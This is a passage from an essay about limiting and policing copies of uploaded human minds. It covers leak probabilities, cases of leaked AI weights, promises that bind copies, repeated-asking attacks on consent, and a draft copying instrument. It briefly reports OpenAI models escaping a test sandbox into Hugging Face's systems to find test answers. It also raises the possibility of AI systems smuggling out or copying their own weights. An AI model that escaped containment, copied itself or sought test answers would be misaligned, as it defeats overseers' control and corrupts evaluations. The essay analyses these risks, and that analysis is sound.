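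Until then, somebody else would have to sue for him. The original is the obvious candidate if he is alive, but his interests may conflict with the copy's. He may want to collect the copy's earnings, or to have the copy deleted as a cheaper rival for his job. In some cases he will be the holder mistreating the copy. A guardian would be more reliable. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and appointed two people to speak for it, which shows that a legislature can grant legal personality to something that cannot speak for itself in court.

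A guardian would also need remedies that suit a mind. In a copyright case, an American court may order the destruction of infringing copies. If the original won such a case over a running copy, the usual order would be to delete the copy, who is the victim. Storing him would be less drastic, but he could remain in storage indefinitely if nobody paid to run him. To free him, a court would have to make someone provide hardware and electricity for as long as he lived. The obvious choice is the holder, who may have no money left after paying damages.

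## Fourth view: the only safe limit is not to make a file that can be copied

Terms, encryption and courts are all ways to control a mindstate after somebody has made it. People who hold the fourth view expect this control to fail sooner or later. A limit on copies has to hold every year at every site that stores the file, and one leaked copy defeats it, because nobody can recall a file from holders who are unknown or unwilling. They conclude that anyone who wants to be sure that strangers never run copies of him should never let anyone make the file.

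Refusing to make the file is much simpler than the other approaches. It does not require a holder who wants willing labour or a device that can resist its owner, and one person can do it alone, provided that nobody scans him by force.

### The story of Miguel Acevedo

The best-known illustration of this view is *Lena*, a short story that the pseudonymous writer qntm published online in 2021. It takes the form of an encyclopaedia article about the first working upload of a human being. A neurology student called Miguel Acevedo agrees to the scan in 2031, and for eighteen years he controls the file fairly well. Research groups receive more than eighty duplicates, each with his permission or that of an organisation he founded to manage the rights. Then he learns that people are sharing the file without permission. He goes to court, but American judges decide he has no right to control how others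 use it, and the copying increases. Together, his copies eventually live more than 152 billion years, or about ten times that, counting illicit modified versions.

The story isn't evidence that any of this is likely, since its author decided how the judges would rule. qntm later wrote a follow-up, *"Lena" isn't about uploading*. In a MetaFilter thread about it, *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a reader remarks that earlier discussion had barely touched on the story's commentary on the present day. But Acevedo does make a realistic mistake in the story. He approves each duplicate separately, and each approval adds another place from which the file can leak.

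### How quickly the risk adds up

Suppose a site that stores a mindstate has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance that the site doesn't leak it in 20 years is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of a leak. If ten independent sites each store a copy for 20 years, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 87%. In general, if n independent sites each have a yearly chance p of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in t years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ. With eighty sites, as in Acevedo's case, and the same 1% yearly chance, the chance of at least one leak in a single year is about 55%.

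The 1% figure is invented, but much better security only delays the problem. If each of the ten sites had a 0.1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% over 20 years and 63% over a century. To keep the total risk below 1% for 20 years, each site's yearly chance would have to be no more than about one in 20,000.

A person who wants to survive, however, has a reason to store backups at more sites, which is why LoadBear lets strangers store him. Suppose someone's survival depends entirely on his backups, and each has a 20% chance of being lost within 20 years. The table compares the risk of loss with the risk of a leak.

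| Independent backups | Chance of losing them all in 20 years | Chance that at least one leaks in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 4% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 87% |

The second backup reduces the risk of death by 16 percentage points and increases the risk of a leak by 15. The third reduces the risk of death by only about 3 points and increases the risk of a leak by 12. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would therefore stop at two backups, while someone who thought a leak five times worse than death would make none. Encrypting the backups and splitting the key would improve these odds, but only until somebody decrypted a backup to run it.

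Pessimists sometimes make the stronger claim that a leak is certain given enough time. This is true if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level, but not if security keeps improving quickly. If the risk at one site starts at 1% a year and halves smoothly every ten years, the chance that the site ever leaks the file is only about 14%. No one knows whether security would improve that steadily, since attackers improve too.

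Some of the damage from a leak fades with time. The original can change his passwords, and his copies' skills will go out of date. But a copy made from a 2040 scan could suffer just as much in 2090, when it would probably be far cheaper to run.

### What happened when AI weights got out

The closest evidence comes from leaked AI weights, since nobody has leaked a human mind. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers. Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted the weights or helped people download them. This made the files a little harder to find, but people kept sharing them and building new models from them. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone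 to download.

Hackers and a customer's employee have also leaked model weights. In October 2022 someone broke into the systems of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image model was soon circulating as a torrent. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed version of a model that Mistral had supplied. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak.

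The clearest example of a quick recall that failed is WizardLM-2, a model that a team of Microsoft researchers published in April 2024. The researchers had full control of the official page and withdrew the model within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. But people who had already downloaded the weights put copies back online.

People also alter the models they download. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, which avoided questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive. A month later the American company Perplexity released a version that it had retrained to answer them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. The site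 took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many altered models remained.

Even removing all of them from Hugging Face would leave the copies on private machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people can run such models on their own hardware, where the developer has little idea how the models are being used. A site called Pirate Face offers open models as torrents and advertises that nobody can ever take them down. That is the site's own claim, but a torrent has no central host to which an owner could send a takedown notice.

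These cases show what happens after an escape but are weak evidence of how often escapes occur. A theft may never become public if the thief keeps quiet and the company doesn't notice it or prefers not to announce it. Still, the security of unreleased models gives some reason for concern. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes how a default setting in Anthropic's publishing software exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. The files it describes included no weights, but a similar mistake could expose a mindstate.

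An insider might also take the weights on purpose. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* warns that a malicious employee could persuade an AI to hand its own weights to a foreign government. It also describes how OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for the answers to the test. A running mind with similar skills might smuggle out its own file. Even if it did so for a good reason, such as escaping a cruel holder, it could end up with a worse one.

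A mindstate would at first be harder to spread than these models. The LLaMA torrent was about 220 gigabytes, which takes half an hour to transfer at one gigabit per second. At that speed, the smallest mindstate in Sandberg and Bostrom's range would take 58 days, long enough for an alert administrator to notice. Even that mindstate would need a large computing cluster to run, whereas hobbyists soon ran the smaller LLaMA models on laptops. Governments, companies and rich criminals would therefore probably be the first to hold a stolen mind, and the police would have fewer suspects until hardware became cheaper.

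### Would a prudent person agree to a scan?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that uploading is imprudent because nobody can eliminate the risk that the procedure fails, a concern separate from leaks. He calls the argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's wager about God and the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. If Searle was right, a person whose brain the scan destroys dies, and the upload that talks like him experiences nothing.

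A prudent person would compare what he could gain from uploading with what he could lose. If years of life are all that matter, uploading is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds the years he has left without it divided by the years it offers. Someone with 50 years left who is offered 500 should accept at any chance above 10%. Agar argues in a chapter of Blackford and Broderick's *Intelligence Unbound* (2014) that people of the future may lose far more by dying than we do, and may gain little from a successful upload. By the time uploading works, medicine may have greatly extended biological life. If a person would live 450 years without uploading and 500 with it, the chance of success has to exceed 90%.

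The philosopher Neil Levy replies in *Searle's wager* that a rule against doing anything that might entail death can't guide anyone, because it forbids too much. This is a good objection to an absolute rule, but it doesn't affect a comparison of odds. Levy's other claim, that uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar thinks, matters more to that comparison.

The calculation is also very different for someone who is dying. *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth 2010) begins with a patient who has a brain aneurysm that will soon kill him. Surgeons can't reach it in the usual way, so his doctor suggests an untested procedure. Hayworth argues that preserving a brain and uploading it later would be a cure for death. By the rule above, a patient with a week to live who is offered 500 years should accept at any chance of success above about 0.004%, so Agar's argument has almost no force for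 him.

In his chapter, Agar also opposes making electronic copies of ourselves. The wager alone doesn't justify this, because someone who survives the scan in his own body hasn't bet his life on the copy being conscious. That person needs another reason to refuse, and the most obvious is what a stranger might do to the copy.

People discussing emulations in online forums have taken this reason to its extreme. They argue that however rare sadists are, a mind that can exist indefinitely will eventually fall into the hands of one, who can then torture many copies at once for as long as he likes. The electricity might not cost him much, since a human brain uses about 20 watts and each copy, on equally efficient hardware, would need about as much power as a light bulb.

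Declining a scan seems a modest precaution compared with the remedies proposed on the forums, which are nearly as alarming as the problem. One participant imagined an association whose members would accept surprise inspections of their computers and use violence to stop everyone else from acquiring the technology. The best solution another could think of was a benevolent AI in control of all the matter in the solar system.

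A common reply is that torture rarely makes money, so it would be a tiny fraction of all the experience that emulations have. This is less comforting to a person deciding whether to be scanned than to one deciding whether the technology is good for the world. The person considering a scan may care more about the worst thing that could happen to a copy of himself than about how pleasant life is for the average emulation.

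The extreme version of the argument also leads to conclusions that most people will reject. If even a tiny risk of endless torture outweighs any amount of happiness, it would be right to destroy other people's brains before anyone could scan them, and perhaps to end civilisation. People who reject this can still refuse a scan for themselves, but they have to weigh the danger against the benefits as they would any other risk, which includes considering how likely a leak is.

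### Does secrecy make emulation safer?

Those odds depend on whether anyone can keep a computer secure. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that developing emulation openly makes it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Eckersley and Sandberg think there is some reason to expect that people can secure them, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software.

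Their recommendation concerns the technology and doesn't require anybody to publish his own mind. But if everyone can download good emulation software, a thief needs only a mindstate and enough hardware to run it. He would also have to steal the software if it were secret.

Recent events support both halves of their conclusion. The Decoder reports that Anthropic drafts leaked in March 2026 predicted a wave of AI models that would exploit security flaws much faster than defenders could respond. But openness helped the defenders a few months later. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it. According to CBS News, the company used open-weight models instead.

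Eckersley and Sandberg also think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This weakens the hope that refusing to be scanned will protect the world as well as the person who refuses. If cautious people refuse for forty years and then a less cautious person agrees, hardware may by then be so cheap that the first mindstate to leak can immediately be run in enormous numbers. With an earlier start, the first leak would happen while few people could afford to run the file, and lawmakers could learn from it.

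### What refusal gives up, and what it can't prevent

A person who refuses to be scanned loses whatever a copy could have offered him, including survival after his body dies. His own secrets and credit are safe from copies, and no copy of him will suffer, but his wages and the weight of his vote still depend on whether other people agree to be copied. In *Lena*, laboratories lose interest in Acevedo for a while because they can get scans from people who demand less control and from people who never consented. To protect wages and the weight of each vote, nearly everyone would have to refuse, or governments everywhere would have to ban scanning.

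A refusal also has to hold after the person dies. LoadBear's brain stayed frozen for nine years before the Society for Digital Adventurism had it scanned, following his recorded wishes. A less scrupulous group could have scanned it against his wishes, and he could not have objected. Anyone who wants to rule out a copy would have to make sure that nobody preserves their brain.

For people who can't decide, preserving the brain without scanning it is a reasonable compromise. A frozen brain is a single object that staff can guard and relatives can bury, and anyone who checked the container would notice if it had been stolen. Until someone scans it, there is no file to leak. The person could ask those storing the brain not to scan it until security has improved, but would have to trust them and their successors to judge when that is.

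Refusing a scan does not stop other people from trying to rebuild someone who left no brain behind. Chalmers discusses reconstructing a person from records such as recordings and writings. With present methods this would produce an imitation, like a chatbot trained on a diary.

For an AI model, following this advice means never training it, because a model, unlike a person, does not exist until training produces the file of weights. A developer who has already trained a model can still keep the weights private or delete them, provided nobody else has a copy. It is too late to do this for published models. Many companies want to keep publishing weights, and in July 2026 more than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit it. If researchers later concluded that a published model could suffer, its developer could not make other people stop running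 it.

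## Does the original's promise bind the copies?

A document that limits copying may bind the original who wrote it, the holder who accepted it, and the copies, who remember it but neither wrote nor accepted it. Suppose Anna lets a laboratory store her mindstate on condition that no more than ten copies of her run at once. She and the laboratory sign the terms on Monday and she is scanned on Tuesday, so every copy will remember signing. Years later, ten copies are running, and one of them wants an eleventh to help with her work.

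The laboratory's position is the simplest because it made a promise to Anna and can't cancel it without her agreement. Anna's position is stranger because she signed partly to restrain herself, fearing that she would one day need money and sell more copies. The copy has made no promises, unless Anna's promises are also the copy's.

### Can Anna make a promise to herself?

Whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. If a friend owes Anna $5, she can tell him to forget it. But if she promises herself never to allow an eleventh copy, she can release herself as soon as she is tempted, so the promise doesn't seem to restrain her. Thomas Hobbes made this point in 1651 about rulers who make laws for themselves: "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

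The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out the modern version of the argument against duties to oneself, which the philosopher Marcus Singer published in 1959. If Anna has a duty to someone, that person has a right against her. Anyone who has a right can give it up, which ends the duty. But nobody can release herself from a duty, so Anna can't have duties to herself. Singer thought people who talk of promising themselves something are only expressing a firm decision.

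Followers of Immanuel Kant reply that some duties to oneself don't come from agreements, so nobody can waive them. Anna can't decide to stop mattering as a person, so she can't release herself from a duty of self-respect. This might rule out consenting to torture, but it doesn't make a cap of ten copies binding, because the cap comes only from Anna's decision.

Paul Schofield also replies that people owe duties to their future selves. A young smoker owes it to her sixty-year-old self to quit, and she can't waive the duty now because she isn't sixty yet. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, objects that this would forbid sensible trade-offs, such as a painful operation next month that prevents more pain later. He also points out that present choices shape what the later self will want, which makes it hard to say that a different choice would have served her better. This second problem is worse with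 copies, since an eleventh copy who exists only because Anna broke her promise can hardly complain that she would have been better off if Anna had kept it, unless the copy's life is miserable.

Schaab prefers to accept that people can release themselves, but denies that this makes the duty empty. Schofield had compared a person with such a duty to a prisoner who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab answers that the prisoner is still restrained until she uses the keys, and that using them may be hard. He cites Yuliya Kanygina's example of a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado. The student hasn't released himself from his duty not to harm himself, but a leading scientist who takes the same drug after careful thought has released himself. By this standard, Anna breaks her promise if she sells an eleventh copy in a panic about the rent, but not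 if she sells it after thinking it over for a month and sincerely changing her mind.

Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, also argues that self-release is possible. But according to Schaab, Muñoz concedes that a duty a person can waive at will gives her no reason to do what it requires, only a reason not to break it without waiving it. Rosati, in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, describes the related worry that promises to oneself may be possible but pointless.

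They may still have some practical effect. Emens (2025), in *Bound*, studies written agreements that people call contracts but never intend to take to court, including contracts with themselves. She cites research on employees who had signed a promise not to join a competitor. Many who learned that no court would enforce it still said they would take it into account before changing jobs. An honest copy might likewise respect the cap because she remembers signing it. But Anna wanted protection from the version of herself who badly needs money, and that version is the most likely to find a reason to ignore the cap.

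### Giving someone else the power to refuse

Anna can avoid the puzzle by giving the power of release to someone else. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be untied. In a Ulysses contract, a person likewise asks someone else to hold her to her present intentions and disregard any later attempt to withdraw. If Anna gives three trustees a veto over new copies and tells them to ignore her pleas, she can no longer release herself at will.

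This solves the logical problem but raises a moral one, because the trustees will be overruling a woman who is telling them what she wants. Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, proposes that the earlier decision has authority only insofar as it is better than her present demand at expressing the values she still holds. It isn't enough that she signed first or was calm when she signed.

Psychiatry already uses self-binding directives. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder may know that during manic episodes she stops sleeping, gives away her savings and refuses treatment. While she is well, she can write an advance directive asking her doctor to admit her to hospital when these signs appear, even if she objects. Dutch law has recognised such directives since 2008.

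If she becomes manic and refuses to go, the doctor should follow the directive, because she probably still cares about her children and her savings, and the directive reflects that better than her refusal does. But if she is well and has decided, after years of treatment, that she would rather risk another episode than live with the side effects of her medication, her refusal is the better guide to her values and the doctor should set the directive aside.

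Because these two situations must be told apart, a good directive lists the signs of relapse in advance and names the person who will judge them. That person shouldn't be a relative who wants control of the patient's money. For the same reason, a holder who profits from a copy's work shouldn't decide whether the copy's objections are a symptom.

### A copy who remembers signing

The copy who wants an eleventh copy made might resemble the manic patient. If the laboratory has edited her to be reckless, or has kept her awake for a week, her demand is weak evidence of what she values, and the trustees should refuse it.

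She might also have a good argument. Anna capped the number of copies at ten because she expected that more than ten would drive down one another's pay. If the copies find that they earn more as a larger team, the cap no longer serves its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Thomas Hill's view that people may properly reconsider a promise to themselves in light of unexpected information. Under Franklin-Hall's test too, the copy's request would then express Anna's values better than the agreement Anna signed does.

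Terms about deletion are harder to defend. Suppose Anna also agreed to let the laboratory delete certain copies after one working day. When she signed, she expected to go home that evening and carry on with her life, but the copy's life would end. The copy values survival as much as Anna did, and if she refuses deletion, her refusal expresses that value at least as well as the signature. The psychiatric patient can expect to leave hospital and enjoy the savings that her directive protected, but a deleted copy gets nothing in return. An employer should therefore need the copy's agreement at the end of the shift as well as the original's beforehand. LoadBear's Instrument does not settle this point.

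This reasoning assumes that Anna and the copy are the same person at different times. If they are different people, the agreement doesn't bind the copy, because it expresses only Anna's view of how someone else should live.

### Same person, successor or someone new?

Philosophers don't agree on what makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them, in which 34% leaned towards psychological continuity, such as memory, and 17% towards the survival of the body or brain. Asked about a teleporter that destroys a traveller and rebuilds him from new matter, 38% leaned towards saying that he survives and 31% that he dies. Anyone drafting a limit on copies therefore needs terms that work whether or not a copy is the same person as the original.

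Some philosophers hold that a person survives as whatever later being is most closely related to her. On this view, the living Anna remains Anna and her copies are other people. If she dies while only one copy exists, that copy becomes Anna and presumably takes on her promises immediately, although nothing about the copy has changed. If there are ten identical copies, none is more closely related to her than the others. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for a person's status to depend on outside facts.

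He also considers treating copying as fission, in which one person survives as two. Each copy would then be bound by Anna's earlier promises, just as people are bound by promises they made the day before. But Anna and her ten copies would also each inherit the original Anna's power to release herself from a promise she made to herself. If any one of them could release all the others, the most easily tempted could remove the cap for everyone. If they all had to agree, a single copy could hold the rest to it forever by refusing.

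It makes more sense to say that the copies owe the cap to one another. That removes Singer's paradox, because each now needs someone else's permission, but copies with identical desires may grant it too readily. In a similar case, Muñoz has promised to drive a friend home from the airport and knows the friend will release him if he asks. He thinks such a promise gives him no reason to provide the ride. Schaab replies that Muñoz must provide it unless he actually asks first. Schaab seems right, and asking would help somewhat in Anna's case, since a copy who has to ask ten others can't act in secret.

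Parfit (1973) argues in *Later selves and moral principles* that a promise binds a later self less firmly when the connections of memory, character and intention between the two parts of a life are weaker. A copy started the day after the scan is more closely connected to the Anna who signed than Anna herself will be in twenty years. On this view, the promise would bind the copy almost completely at first, then bind both women less as they changed.

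Parfit gives the example of a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke it. She refuses, because she made her promise to the young man and believes that only he could release her.

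Her loyalty is admirable, but if the older man is a different person, the younger one gave away someone else's land. Schofield draws a similar lesson from the story, that people owe it to themselves not to severely restrict their future choices. Anna would give away more than land if she promised a copy's labour or consented to its deletion. The more her copies differ from her, the less right she has to make such promises for them.

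The copy might instead be a successor, like an heir. Someone who accepts an inheritance usually has to pay the dead person's debts out of it, but can refuse both. Similarly, a copy who used Anna's money and reputation would have to respect the limits attached to them, but wouldn't be bound if she took a new name and started with nothing. This rule suits LoadBear, whose copies all rely on one reputation. It is less fair to a copy with no money, who can't return the memories and skills she woke up with and may have no other way to earn a living.

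Bostrom and Shulman give an argument for sharing responsibility among copies. People hold a man of fifty responsible for what he did at twenty, and two copies made yesterday may be much more alike than he and his younger self. The argument is persuasive for anything Anna did before the scan. If she committed fraud on Monday, a copy made on Tuesday who remembers planning it can't easily plead innocence. The argument is much less persuasive for what one copy does after the scan, because the others can't control her.

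Bostrom and Shulman add that the law may need to restrict a single instance's freedom to sell the valuable knowledge it holds, because otherwise nobody would pay to train such minds. A copy who sold her own file would also be selling the other copies' secrets, so they should have a say.

If the copy is a new person, Anna's signature binds only Anna. The copy can still benefit from the laboratory's promises, just as a child can benefit from a contract between a parent and a school. But Anna can't commit the copy to a lifetime of work, any more than a parent can commit a child to one.

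A carefully drafted instrument need not depend on which of these theories is right. Terms that protect the copy should bind the holder whoever she is, and terms that burden the copy should apply only if she accepts them after she starts running. The cap also protects other people's wages and votes, and a copy shouldn't be able to escape it by declaring herself a new person. The cap's authority has to come from the law rather than from Anna's promise.

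### Why a copy's agreement proves little

Asking each copy to accept the terms works only if the holder can't keep asking until she agrees. A holder who can rewind her can do exactly that, and she will remember only the pitch that worked. If each pitch has a 1% chance of persuading her, the chance that she refuses 300 times in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the holder has about a 95% chance of getting a yes. He has to vary the pitch, because an identical copy given identical input will normally give the same answer.

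The table shows how many attempts he needs for a 95% chance of success. It assumes ten-minute pitches and the hardware rental prices from LoadBear's story, about $7,000 a year in 2040 and $90 a year in 2050.

| Chance that one pitch succeeds | Attempts needed | Cost in 2040 | Cost in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | $4 | 5 cents |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | $40 | 51 cents |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | $4,000 | $51 |
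| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | $400,000 | $5,100 |

These figures understate the risk that the copy will give in, because they treat each attempt as independent, whereas the holder learns from every refusal. He can also save the copy after each concession and continue from there. *Secure homes for digital people* warns that an attacker needs to find only one moment when the mind lowers its guard and can then build on it. Suppose the holder wants three concessions in turn, each with a 1% chance per attempt. He would need about 300 attempts on average if he saved the copy after each concession, compared with a million if he had to start over after every refusal.

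Asking repeatedly also makes a yes much weaker evidence that a copy is willing. Suppose an inspector thinks a copy is equally likely to be willing or unwilling. A willing copy says yes 90% of the time when asked once, and an unwilling one 1% of the time. After a single honest request, a yes makes it about 99% likely that the copy is willing. If the holder has secretly asked up to 300 times, both kinds of copy almost always end up saying yes, so a yes leaves the probability at about 51%. An inspector therefore needs to know how many times the holder asked. A tamper-resistant counter that prevents rewinding would help, and so would a rule that consent counts only if the copy gives it directly to an outsider.

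Neither precaution helps if the employer looks for a person who will readily agree, rather than a moment when a given person will agree. If one person in a million would accept any working conditions, about 8,000 people alive today would, and the employer needs to copy only one of them. That person might agree at the first request, with full information and no pressure. Bostrom and Shulman's exploited underclass could arise this way without anyone forging or forcing consent. If the employer made a million copies, a survey might find that 99% of workers were content with their conditions, but their answers would all reflect one person's opinion.

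Bostrom and Shulman conclude that informed consent can't reliably protect even minds as capable as a human adult. In many countries, workers already can't waive their right to the minimum wage. An instrument for copies likewise needs some terms that nobody can waive.

### A model instrument

The table below contains a draft instrument for Anna. It borrows several ideas from LoadBear and adds a cap, which his terms lack. The numbers are only examples. The outside body could be a court-appointed guardian, a charity or a public agency, as long as the holder doesn't control it.

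| Subject | Draft term | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a copy | Any stored or running mind derived from Anna's mindstate, however much someone has edited or trained it. | The holder changes a few memories and claims to have made somebody else. |
| Number and counting | At most ten copies may be active. A copy counts from her first start until the outside body records that she is in long-term storage. Together they may live at most ten years of their own time per calendar year. | The holder pauses copies in rotation so that only ten run at any moment, or runs ten at a hundred times normal speed. |
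| Who may authorise | Anna and two of her three trustees must approve each start. After her death, all three trustees must approve. No copy may approve another. | The holder persuades one copy to authorise a million, or presents a copy as Anna. |
| Who may waive a term | The affected copy must ask the outside body in private and confirm the request after 30 days. Waiving the cap also needs the approvals required for a new start. Nobody may waive the ban on torture or the right to outside contact. | The holder asks 300 times and reports only the last answer. |
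| Edits | The copy must consent beforehand. The outside body then shows the result to a saved earlier state of her, which may reverse the edit. | The holder edits the copy so that she approves of the edit. |
| Rollback | The copy must consent beforehand, or have left written instructions for the kind of damage that has occurred. The outside body records every rollback. | The holder erases a refusal, or damages the copy and calls the rollback a repair. |
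| Short-lived copies | A copy may agree to stop at a set time, but may choose storage instead when the time comes. The holder must keep enough data to restore her. | The employer treats consent given before copying as consent to deletion. |
| Outside contact | The copy may speak privately to the outside body at any time, and it may inspect the machine without notice. | The holder cuts the connection, or forges the replies. |
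| Expiry | Permission to start copies ends after 20 years unless Anna or her trustees renew it. Protections for existing copies never end. | The holder waits for the terms to expire, then does as he likes. |
| Who may enforce | Anna, any copy, any trustee or the outside body may each act alone. | The only person entitled to complain has died, accepted a bribe or become the holder. |

The definition of a copy has a precedent in LoadBear's terms, which let people build new minds from his raw brain scans. The Instrument covers any result that still counts as LoadBear, and he claims any other result as a derivative work that nobody may handle without a LoadBear's permission. A commenter on *Secure homes for digital people* raised a different danger, that someone could train an AI model to imitate a person. Neither LoadBear's wording nor Anna's would cover a model that imitates her, because training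 it doesn't duplicate her mindstate. Anna could add a separate ban on using her copies' conversations to train such a model.

The limit on total lifetime is needed because a cap on the number of copies does little if their speed is unlimited. A copy running a hundred times faster than a human can do a century's work in a year, and Bostrom and Shulman hold that she would also have a century's worth of experience.

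Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting a mind's earlier saved states approve or veto edits after seeing their effects. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* extends the idea to preserving whole minds so that people can consult them about future choices. A saved state of Anna could settle arguments about what her terms mean, but whoever controlled that state could also ask her 300 times. She would know nothing of the intervening years, and waking her would add to the number of running copies. The outside body should therefore consult her rarely and record every question.

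At LoadBear's prices, an office that used a thousand short-lived copies a day would spend $200,000 on storage to meet its duty to preserve each day's copies. For AIs, Bostrom and Shulman suggest a cheaper method, which is to keep the starting file and a record of everything that affected the program as it ran, so that someone could recreate its final state exactly. LoadBear's mindstate is about 100 petabytes. If an hour of sights, sounds and other inputs took up ten gigabytes, a ten-millionth as much, the office could store each day's records for about two cents.

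Recreating a copy from such a record would mean running her whole hour again, including any part she had hated. A thief with the record and the starting file could also recreate her, so the holder would have to encrypt the record. Some employers would object to keeping a record at all, because they use short-lived copies so that no trace of a confidential conversation remains.

The 30-day delay gives a copy time to recover from pressure or a bad mood, but it helps only if the outside body speaks to her during those 30 days. Otherwise the holder can rewind her on day 29 and start the persuasion again.

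A copy also needs a real chance to refuse terms that burden her. If her only alternative is storage, she may accept almost anything. Anna could require the laboratory to deposit $7,000 before starting each copy, which would pay for a year of hardware while the copy looked for other work. This would make copies more expensive, and some holders would choose a mind with fewer conditions.

### Pledges by AI developers

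A holder can also make a promise without an agreement with the original. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Bostrom and Shulman had recommended something similar, so that people could later revive today's AIs if those AIs turned out to have interests. The pledge prevents one kind of irreversible loss, but it doesn't limit the number of copies or how people treat them.

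It also has the weakness that Hobbes described, because Anthropic can release itself. The company did so with another pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

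A company may have good reasons for such a change, since a pause achieves less if rivals carry on. But Anthropic alone judged whether those reasons were good enough, and nobody outside the company could block the change. A stored model is in a worse position than the public, because it can't even object while nobody is running it. Anthropic could strengthen the preservation pledge by giving the weights to an independent archive under a contract it couldn't cancel alone, although each archive would be another place the weights could leak from.

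## Can an unauthorised copy be found?

Anna's terms let an outside body inspect any machine that runs one of her copies, but inspectors can't visit a machine they don't know about. If a thief copies her mindstate, the original file stays where it was and her ten authorised copies go on working as before, so nothing is missing to reveal the theft. To find the eleventh copy, someone has to notice a trace of that copy itself, such as a message, a piece of work, a rented computer or an electricity bill.

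### Missed check-ins

A clan can keep a register of its authorised copies and expect each one to report regularly. LoadBear's copies do this through their own network. When he wrote his guide, 2,387 of them were running, and another 182 had started but failed to check in on schedule. He lists these 182 as presumed or confirmed to be paused or deleted, but doesn't say how many are confirmed. Silence could also mean a broken connection or a kidnapping, so somebody would have to investigate about one in every fourteen copies on the register.

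A check-in exposes a holder who takes a registered copy off the network, but not one who starts a copy without registering it. LoadBear numbers his copies in the order they publicly announce themselves, and he calls keeping track of the others "downright impossible".

A thief can also duplicate a registered copy and leave the registered one running, so that no check-in is late. The duplicate knows the same passwords and could report in the other's name. If both reported, the registrar would see two messages instead of one, so a careful thief would stop the duplicate from reporting. A holder who wanted to mistreat the registered copy could save her state beforehand. Whenever a report was due, the holder could wake the saved version, who would not remember the mistreatment, and give her some excuse for the missing time.

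### Copies that report themselves

A copy who can get a message out would be an investigator's best witness. LoadBear expects a copy held by someone deranged to try first to survive and then to alert other LoadBears. A copy who suspected his holder had altered his library would assume he was being watched and try not to reveal which items had made him suspicious. A captive might therefore wait years for a safe moment to send a message, and he would never reach one if his holder rewound him every evening.

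A copy also has to know that she is unauthorised. She wakes with her memories up to the scan, and whoever started her tells her what has happened since. A thief could show her forged approvals from Anna and the trustees. She could check a digital signature against a public key that Anna memorised before the scan, but only with software the thief doesn't control.

Even a copy who knows the truth may stay silent. LoadBear describes a copy started in Hejaz, in former Saudi Arabia, where it was illegal even to bring in his mindstate. Local law required him to report the person who had started him and then delete himself. He ignored it, and by his latest blog post he was teaching schoolgirls to program. If courts order infringing copies destroyed, a captive copy has the same reason to keep quiet. A government that wants copies to come forward has to promise not to destroy them.

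An AI system might also make an unauthorised copy of itself, and that copy would probably have no wish to report.

### Recognising a mind by its work

If a holder sells what a copy produces, customers may recognise the author. In LoadBear's story, students have used copies of him to cheat in tests, and in every known case the answers were obviously his. He adds that the known cases can't include any that nobody discovered. A list of copies that investigators have caught would likewise leave out any they missed.

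Software can already make a fair guess at who wrote a text if there are only a few possible authors. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reviews a study in which a language model chose among ten possible authors of film reviews and blog posts, and was right about 85% of the time. Investigators looking for an unauthorised copy of a mind would usually have more than ten candidates to consider.

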